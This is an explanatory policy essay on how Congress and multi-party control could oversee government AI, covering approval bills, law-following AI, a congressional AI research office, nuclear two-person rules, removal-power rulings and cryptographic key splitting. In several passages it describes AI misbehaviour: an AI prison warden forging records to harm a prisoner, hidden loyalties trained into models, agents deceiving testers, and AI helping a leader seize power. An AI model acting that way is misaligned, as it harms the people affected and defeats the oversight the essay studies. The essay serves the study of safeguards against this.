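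AI enforcement software could also do harm under a President who doesn't use it to target enemies. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases and mostly ignore trivial ones. Software that catches nearly every offender would make the same statutes much more punitive without any legislator voting for that change.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, the department could build and test this system but would need a statute to use it. The terms below are invented, but Congress could demand terms like them.

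| Subject | Possible term in the approval bill |
|---|---|
| Crimes | Violent crime and fraud above $100,000 |
| Searches | By type of crime; a search for a named person needs a judge's order |
| Users | Trained career investigators, no political appointees |
| Human decisions | Applying for warrants and recommending prosecution |
| Records | A permanent log of searches, including the people whom prosecutors passed over |
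| Changes | Security repairs allowed; new sources of data forbidden |
| Duration | Two years, ending early if anyone disables the log |

The record of people whom prosecutors passed over would be especially useful, because comparing them with the 200 defendants would expose a pattern not visible in any single case. Congress could impose most of these terms through a general law, without voting on individual systems. But a vote on a particular system lets members ask whether that system can meet the terms, for instance whether an administrator could quietly switch off the log. Congress tried something similar in 2003, when it barred agencies from deploying Total Information Awareness without a specific authorisation.

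### Why general rules may not be enough

O'Keefe's argument starts with the officials AI would replace, whose willingness to refuse or expose unlawful orders restrains the President. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* adds that AI seems to weaken two other checks on national security officials, namely leaks and tensions between agencies.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents loyal to their bosses but not committed to the law. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may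 get nothing, because the system is not a "person" whom anyone can sue, the medical staff were deceived, and in some states the government itself is immune.

Congress or the states could close that gap by letting victims sue the government, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version of this for federal AI. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight, so they also want governments to use law-following AI in such roles. These agents would be designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal methods when carrying out lawful ones. Officials could deploy an agent only after it reached a minimum score on tests of this behavior. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which evaluates the idea, explains that the idea builds on the law of agency, under which people who act for others must still obey the law.

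Legal knowledge may be the easier part of building an AI agent that follows the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports that an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams, while an earlier one got no higher than a B in 2022. The workshop participants found the design choices harder, such as whether the agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, and how strictly it should obey rules that people routinely bend. An agent might also learn to refuse men's requests more often than women's because its training data linked men with violence.

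An AI agent that always followed the law could still help with the mortgage prosecutions, because each case looks lawful by itself. O'Keefe notes that AI companies already guide their models with documents that combine firm prohibitions with descriptions of good character. A statute could hardly define good character, but legislators could examine how a particular model had behaved, much as senators examine a nominee's past.

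The comparison with Senate confirmation is central to the proposal. The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm the executive's principal officers, but vetting every employee would leave senators little time for anything else. O'Keefe reasons that if a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the person in charge.

Comparing the proposal to Senate confirmation understates how demanding it is. A nominee needs a simple majority in one chamber, while an AI system would need approval from both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate. One argument for the stricter requirement is that an agency can run a thousand copies of an AI system but can't copy an official. A bill also lets Congress attach binding conditions, which senators can't do to a nominee.

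*Law-Following AI* gives several reasons to doubt the wisdom of an outright ban, though a ban would be simpler. Citizens would miss out on faster and better services, and foreign governments might still use AI. Officials may also need trusted AI systems to supervise AI that people can no longer check unaided. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out a ban in some areas. Individual approval would keep such a ban in place but let Congress make exceptions.

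Approval bills would also bring into public view decisions that officials and suppliers now make in private. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input. The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, argued over mass surveillance as a contract term. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members of Congress would have to vote on the issue if the AI system did domestic intelligence work.

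### Gridlock

O'Keefe considers congressional dysfunction perhaps the most compelling objection to the proposal. Deadlock would be acceptable if it blocked a tool of political repression, but much worse if a system that could find kidnapped children had to wait a year because the two parties were fighting about something else.

O'Keefe replies that Congress should choose the Protected Use Cases carefully, so that most of the government can adopt AI without a vote. O'Keefe also argues that even flawed congressional oversight is better than none, because automating the executive without much stronger oversight by Congress would probably be disastrous. As precedent, O'Keefe notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations. That history is good evidence that Congress has the authority to make such detailed decisions, but weak evidence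 that it can make them quickly for a far larger government.

Virginia's experience is more encouraging, since its legislature replaced a ban on police facial recognition with detailed rules permitting it about a year later. Congress would probably be slower. O'Keefe does not propose a deadline for voting, though Congress could promise one, as it has for some trade agreements. The procedures for those agreements usually forbid amendments, which would remove much of the bargaining that makes O'Keefe's idea attractive.

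The proposal also has no exception for emergencies. One would be useful during a terrorist attack, but Presidents have used a similar exception for arms sales to avoid waiting for Congress. An exception that allowed deployment for perhaps ten days, and that only a new statute could extend, would be harder to abuse.

Getting the original ban through Congress could be even harder. Rozenshtein, who suggested congressional authorisation for high-capability AI seven months before O'Keefe's article, found it very hard to imagine a veto-proof majority for it. O'Keefe does not explain how Congress would overcome this problem. A President might sign the ban in return for something else, or shortly before leaving office, but neither is a reliable plan.

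### The Congressional AI Research Office

Members of Congress would need help to judge the crime-search system. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 per cent were very satisfied with what they had. R Street's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* reports 33 per cent fewer committee staff than in 1994 and 39 per cent fewer staff at support agencies such as GAO.

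Congress once had a specialist body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972, and it gave legislators technical assessments and advice for more than two decades, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress later stopped funding it.

O'Keefe proposes a successor called the Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). Its engineers would examine each proposed system and how the agency developed it, and could run their own tests. They would still rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside evaluators, so they would need to recognize badly designed tests. Members of Congress could try prototypes in a secure setting, and staff with security clearances could review classified systems.

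CAIRO would have majority staff, minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have guaranteed resources and could question a favourable assessment. This would give each party advisers it can trust, but it could also produce two conflicting reports on the same test results, with most members believing their own party's. A safer arrangement would have the nonpartisan staff run and publish the basic tests, and leave the party staff to argue about whether the risks are acceptable.

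O'Keefe admits that these resources are unlikely to "wake Congress from its current slumber". Money also can't fully solve the problem of detecting lawless behaviour by AI agents. *Law-Following AI* warns that detection will get harder as agents become more capable of deception, and a system that can deceive its users might also deceive CAIRO's testers.

### New versions and unclear boundaries

Permitted modifications work well for small changes, but replacing the underlying model is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier of the crime-search system retires the model that Congress approved and offers a better one. The purpose, data and users stay the same, but the new model may flag different behaviour as suspicious. O'Keefe's examples of allowed and forbidden changes do not settle whether Congress must vote again.

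One solution would be for the approval bill to set tests that every new model must pass. But Congress could not safely let CAIRO decide whether a model had passed, because the Supreme Court has held that officials whom Congress controls may not carry out laws. An executive official would have to certify the result, though CAIRO could publish any disagreement. The executive would then regain some of the discretion that the proposal takes away.

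The exemption for narrow AI could be a larger loophole. O'Keefe accepts that narrow systems carry serious risks but thinks they are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilising scale. That is probably true of a single face-matching program. But an agency could connect that program to others that link bank records, rank suspects and fill in warrant applications, and together they could do most of what the crime-search system does. The statute would need to classify connected tools by what they do together.

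Read literally, the ban would also cover general-purpose chatbots, so a prosecutor would need an act of Congress to have one shorten a memo. O'Keefe would limit the ban to specific types of AI but leaves the definitions to Congress. The testing exemption also needs a firm boundary, since a department could call a nationwide search a trial. O'Keefe calls this a manageable drafting task. The 2003 law on passenger screening supports that view, because it barred TSA from using test results to delay or turn away travellers.

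### Loyal majorities and presidential resistance

A President's party with comfortable majorities in both chambers could approve the crime-search system in a week, perhaps as one page of a huge spending bill. O'Keefe offers no direct safeguard against a majority that wants the abuse, though CAIRO's minority staff could object and an expiry date would force another vote later. O'Keefe recommends expiry dates only for particularly risky systems, but every approval should probably have one, because a President could veto a repeal.

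A President might also claim that Congress has no right to interfere with military systems. O'Keefe's article does not address that claim, although its history of troops and rations supports Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces. The military uses on O'Keefe's list are domestic, and Congress has restricted domestic use of the armed forces since the nineteenth century. An approval rule for weapons on a foreign battlefield would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the President's claim to command is stronger there.

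The constitutional dispute might be just as hard over prosecutions. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court described the executive as having exclusive authority to decide which crimes to investigate and prosecute. A President could argue that a ban on the crime-search system invades that authority. Congress could reply that it is regulating how officials investigate without choosing whom they investigate. For example, Congress has required a judge's order for most wiretaps since 1968.

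If a President ignored the ban, someone would have to find out and bring a case. Rozenshtein warns that officials could read a statute narrowly or hide a system behind classification. CAIRO's cleared staff could examine a secret system that the President had submitted, but not one unknown to Congress.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has controlled a secret and highly technical government programme before. In 1946 it put atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how the committee became one of the most powerful in congressional history.

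The committee had nine members from each chamber, and no party could hold more than five of each chamber's nine seats. It alone handled bills on civilian and military atomic energy. By law, the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while a 1946 law limited most other committees to ten.

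Access to information made a great difference. Senator Stuart Symington had spent years on the Armed Services Committee, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had and where it kept them only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee also gained control over spending in stages. At first the commission had permanent authorisation and did not need regular approval from Congress for its programmes. A 1954 law required authorisation for new construction and land purchases, and by 1963 the requirement covered all of the commission's activities. The committee wrote an authorisation bill every year from 1955. Both chambers rarely amended its recommendations, and only four of the annual bills from 1958 onward needed a conference to reconcile House and Senate versions. The committee's own members conducted these conferences.

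From 1951 the committee could also review certain decisions before they took effect. Before sharing restricted data with another country, for instance, the commission had to submit its plan to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress a chance to block it. *INS v. Chadha* later ended vetoes of this kind, but O'Keefe's proposal does not require one.

This record is good evidence that legislators can oversee difficult technology. The committee's members learned the subject, obtained secrets and influenced decisions while officials were still making them. A united committee almost always got its way in Congress, even when the administration strongly opposed it.

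But the members used this power mainly to expand nuclear technology. They believed in it, pushed a cautious commission to do more, and from 1957 used authorisation bills to start projects that the executive opposed. Symington was shocked by the influence within the committee of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 1976 Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then reactor safety, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons worried many more members of Congress, and Congress abolished the committee the following year.

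Critics were largely right that the committee promoted atomic energy, though it did so openly and the country gained nuclear submarines and power stations as a result. Secrecy made the committee's enthusiasm harder to challenge. Other members of Congress knew little about atomic energy, and both chambers usually received a single agreed proposal instead of competing ones. Representative Craig Hosmer, who sat on the committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

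An AI committee could develop the same habits. Its members would spend years with the agencies and suppliers whose systems they judged, and some would represent districts with data centres. CAIRO's party staffs would help if one party tried to mislead the other. Such staffs would have helped much less with atomic energy, because leading members of both parties wanted the same thing. Fear of falling behind China could also unite the parties over AI.

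Congress could reduce this risk by making more than one committee examine each system. For the crime-search system, the judiciary committees might ask about wrongful prosecutions while the intelligence committees examined the data. Review would take longer than with a single joint committee, and more people would see the secrets, but members with different responsibilities would be more likely to notice different faults.

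Copying only the atomic energy committee's right to information would achieve little. The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter still requires the energy secretary and the nuclear regulator to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", but they now owe this duty to ordinary committees. The House and Senate intelligence committees have had a similar right since the 1970s, yet in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional. The atomic energy committee could demand answers more effectively because officials also needed its support to get their programmes authorised every year.

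## Requiring several parties to consent

Under multi-party control, no person or body can deploy, change or keep running a system alone. Those who must agree could be officials in one agency, different branches of government, rival political parties or several countries. For example, requiring a vote in Congress makes the President obtain consent from people outside the White House.

### Why a leader with AI might need fewer helpers

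*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that seizing a state requires other people's cooperation. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and a president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to issue the orders and police to clear the streets, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do most of this work, a leader who commanded them would need far fewer people to cooperate.

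Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later installs without knowing about it. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who might resist.

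They recommend that governments use contracts and laws to make developers guard against this, and that both the executive and the legislature hire enough technical staff to oversee advanced AI. Government AI should not serve partisan interests. Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

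A coup is the extreme case, and armies still depend on many people. But the same logic applies to smaller abuses, such as a politically biased search for mortgage fraud, which might need only a few cooperative officials. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* expects AI to begin replacing federal workers "sooner or later". Buying from several suppliers also has drawbacks, since the Pentagon would have more companies to vet and an enemy would have more software to break into.

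### What another signature is worth

Suppose a department asks three reviewers about every AI system it wants to deploy. In this invented example, each reviewer would approve 20 per cent of harmful deployments and refuse 10 per cent of good ones. Their mistakes are independent, so one reviewer's error does not make another's more likely.

If all three must approve, a harmful system gets through only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time. But a good system is approved only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of the time, so the department loses 27.1 per cent of good systems.

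If two approvals are enough, a harmful system gets through when exactly two reviewers are wrong (9.6 per cent) or all three are (0.8 per cent). The last two columns of the table assume 100 proposals, 10 of them harmful.

| Approvals needed | Harmful deployments approved | Good deployments blocked | Harmful systems deployed | Good systems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, acting alone | 20% | 10% | 2 | 9 |
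| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | About 1 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.08 | 24.4 |

Requiring consent from two of three reviewers lets through fewer harmful deployments than relying on a lone reviewer, and it also blocks fewer good ones. Moving from two of three to unanimity prevents about one more harmful deployment but blocks about 22 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful deployment does at least 23 times as much damage as losing a good one. A bad tool for translating letters probably wouldn't do that much damage, but a system that chooses whom to prosecute easily could. The threshold also depends on how often departments propose harmful systems. If only one proposal in 100 were harmful, the damage would have to be about 250 times as great.

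### Reviewers with the same boss

The 0.8 per cent figure assumes that the reviewers decide independently, which is hard to achieve inside a government. Suppose the President presses for 15 of every 100 harmful deployments, and all three reviewers give way each time. Each reviewer could still approve 20 per cent of harmful deployments overall, but a unanimity rule would now let through slightly more than 15 per cent of them.

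Reviewers can also fail together without any pressure. Members of one party may all overlook how a system treats the other party's voters. Colleagues in one agency may all rely on the same test report. If the reviewers all ask the same AI model to summarise the evidence, a mistake or hidden loyalty in that model may skew all their decisions.

Suppose one of the three reviewers were replaced with an outsider whom the President cannot influence. If the outsider also approved 20 per cent of harmful deployments, requiring unanimity would let through about 3 per cent of them instead of 15 per cent. Adding more reviewers who give way to the President would hardly change the 15 per cent. The Pentagon's three-official weapons review has this weakness.

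### Different rules for starting and stopping

If any one of three reviewers can halt a running system, keeping it on requires the consent of all three. With the invented numbers, the reviewers would stop 99.2 per cent of harmful systems at each review, but also 27.1 per cent of good ones. If their mistakes each year were independent of earlier ones, about 39 per cent of good systems would survive three yearly reviews.

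Requiring many people's consent to start a system but only one person's to stop it makes sense when officials can manage without the system for a while. If one reviewer wrongly stops the hypothetical fraud model, investigators can select files by hand, though the agency loses some money to false claims.

For other systems, a wrongful halt is dangerous. If one official can switch off the gun that protects a base from drones, an enemy can disable it by bribing that official or stealing one password. The bills that would let one Secretary order a model's shutdown create a similar risk for hospitals and benefit offices that depend on it.

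Separating a pause from a halt solves part of the problem. Any one of the three reviewers could pause a system for 72 hours, after which it would resume unless two of them voted to end its use. With the same invented numbers, reviewers would still interrupt 27.1 per cent of good systems but end only 2.8 per cent. However, 9.6 per cent of harmful systems would resume after the pause because only one reviewer had objected. Even 72 hours is too long for the drone gun to be off, so its crew would need another weapon, or an older version of the software, before anyone paused it.

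Officials can also restart a system in parts. When OpenAI paused a major training run in August 2026, it assessed individual workloads before letting them resume and prioritized moving safety work into secured environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI was managing its own research, but the disability agency could similarly let the fraud model rank files again before letting it withhold payments.

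### Two keys in the bunker, one decision in the White House

Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a dangerous technology that takes more than one person to use. The two-person rule applies to the crews who handle and launch the weapons, but the President alone decides whether to use them.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the steps in a US nuclear launch. The President confirms his identity to a command centre with a code from a plastic card. The centre then sends launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew checks the message against codes in its safe, then votes to launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if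 the six officers in the other three crews refused.

This voting rule makes it hard for a single rogue crew to start a war and for a few reluctant crews to prevent one. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, have also prevented unauthorised use since the 1960s. Patell and Guest point out that the locks constrain individuals, not the military as a whole.

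The President's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a restraint on generals. The written order to drop the first atomic bombs cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, not President Truman's. Truman took control of any further use of the bombs in August 1945, and Knight-Boyle thinks a major reason was probably that Truman had been left out of much of the planning.

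Military leaders can advise the President on a launch order, but they must then transmit and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, they must refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected launch order should ask for more information rather than say "no". The delay this creates depends on a person who is willing to ask, and an AI system in the same position might simply pass on the order.

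Members of Congress have proposed adding a second decision-maker for nuclear launches. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to approve any nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters would have the Secretary of Defense certify that the launch order is valid and legal. National security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would also require the Attorney General's certification, except when an enemy is attacking.

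Knight-Boyle finds problems with all of these. A Secretary appointed by the President is a weak check, and letting an unelected official veto the commander in chief may be unconstitutional. A second official whose consent was always required might be dead or unreachable when missiles were on their way. She concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as the weapons exist.

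The argument about time is strong for nuclear retaliation, when a President may have less than ten minutes to decide, but weak for deploying an AI system, which reviewers can usually study for weeks. The argument about independence applies just as much to AI. Requiring two engineers to approve every change to a model would stop either from tampering with it alone, but would do little against an agency head who could give orders to both.

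### Officials the President cannot fire

Congress used to be able to make reviewers more independent by putting them on commissions whose members the President could remove only for a good reason. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled that decision on 29 June by six votes to three. In March 2025 President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because their service did not fit his priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. The Court held that this limit was unconstitutional because officials who exercise executive power act for the President, who must therefore be able to remove them at will.

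The Court treated three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against businesses, and suing in federal court. An AI commission that could order a company to shut down a model would have similar power. A commission that could order the disability agency to stop using its fraud model would be directing part of the executive branch, which is hard to call anything but executive power. Congress therefore probably cannot give executive officials a binding power to halt government AI if the President cannot remove them.

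Some exceptions may survive. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that on the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could keep her job while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes that ruling more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. In *Slaughter*, the Court also left open the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and noted that bodies which only investigate and inform may not hold executive power at all. An independent AI auditor with no power to give orders might therefore be lawful.

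Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion also argues against multi-party control inside the executive. Most early American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the Constitution's drafters thought this made the governors too weak. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He added that agencies protected from the President are still subject to politics because they often become more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the early history was much less clear than Roberts suggested and that the Court was unsettling more than a century of practice.

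Roberts is right that voters find it easier to blame one person than five. But his argument relies on voters being able to remove a President who abuses power, so it does little to address the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where a leader uses AI to prevent voters from doing so.

### What Congress can still require

*Slaughter* limits which officials may be protected from dismissal, but it does not stop Congress from requiring several approvals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules on agency procedure. Congress could require an agency to have a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a bare majority of votes before it acts.

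The effect of a dismissal then depends on the legal default. Suppose the fraud model is unlawful until four of five commissioners approve it. If the President fires two who object, the other three cannot approve it, and the model stays off. If the model is instead lawful until the commissioners vote to halt it, firing the objectors keeps it on. The President's removal power therefore weakens a power to halt much more than a power to withhold approval.

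The President could still nominate friendlier replacements, though the Senate would have to confirm them. The law would also need to stop temporary appointees from voting, or the President could fill the empty seats within a day. In 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The Attorney General resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired Cox. The public reaction badly weakened Nixon. Officials whom a President can fire may still draw public attention to an abuse and make it politically damaging.

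Federal judges are the clearest exception to the removal power, because the President cannot fire them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already reviews the government's yearly certifications and procedures for Section 702 surveillance, which is a precedent for judges approving a programme as well as single searches. A judge could check whether an AI system's safeguards meet a statute, but would be poorly placed to decide whether using the system was wise.

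### Consent from the opposition

Many commissions reserve seats for people outside the President's party. If no party may hold more than three of five seats and approval takes four votes, at least one member from outside the largest party has to agree. This rule would make reviewers less likely to share a political blind spot, and it would suit systems that could help the government monitor or prosecute its opponents.

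But an opposition member may also refuse a good system to deny the President a success. If one of the three reviewers in the earlier example refused 40 per cent of good deployments for this reason, and the other two still refused 10 per cent each, unanimity would block 51 per cent of good deployments. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or prevent it from acting at all. The Federal Election Commission, where neither party may hold more than three of the six seats and most decisions take four votes, often deadlocks.

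Presidents can also choose opposition members who mostly agree with them. Congress cannot prevent this by letting the opposition's leaders appoint commissioners, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who carry out the law. Those leaders can, however, recommend names, and senators can refuse to confirm anyone else.

### Split keys and tamper-evident logs

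Engineers can build some of these rules into the system. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret key among several people. Suppose any three of five officials should be able to unlock a model's weights. Engineers pick a random curve, *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², in which *s* is the key, and give each official one point on it. Any three points determine the curve and so reveal *s*. Two points are compatible with every possible key, so two officials who conspire learn nothing about the key.

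Splitting the key protects the model only while it is locked. Once three officials have unlocked it, someone could copy the weights and use them without the officials' consent. A stronger design would require several digital signatures for every update and every monthly renewal of the system's permission to run. The computer chips would have to enforce this requirement, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits on AI may take several years to develop. Monthly renewal would also mean that if the officials who held the keys died in an attack, the drone gun would shut down when its permission expired.

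Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide what officials did. Each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. An administrator could still hide the change by recomputing every later fingerprint, unless someone outside the agency had kept a recent one to compare. A court or the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee could keep one. Comparing fingerprints only produces information, so *Slaughter* may also let Congress give that job to an auditor whom the President cannot fire. But the log doesn't cover a second copy of the model that officials run somewhere else.

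### Control shared between countries

Governments have occasionally shared control of a weapon. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

Patell and Guest consider a looser version for AI, in which the United States would promise rivals not to use very powerful systems to threaten their survival. To reassure them, the US government would keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

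The number of chips is hard to set, because a loss large enough to deter an aggressive President might be too large for Congress to accept. A country with overwhelming military AI might also take the chips back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first. In an unrelated dispute, the host could threaten to cut off American agencies that needed the chips for ordinary work. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.
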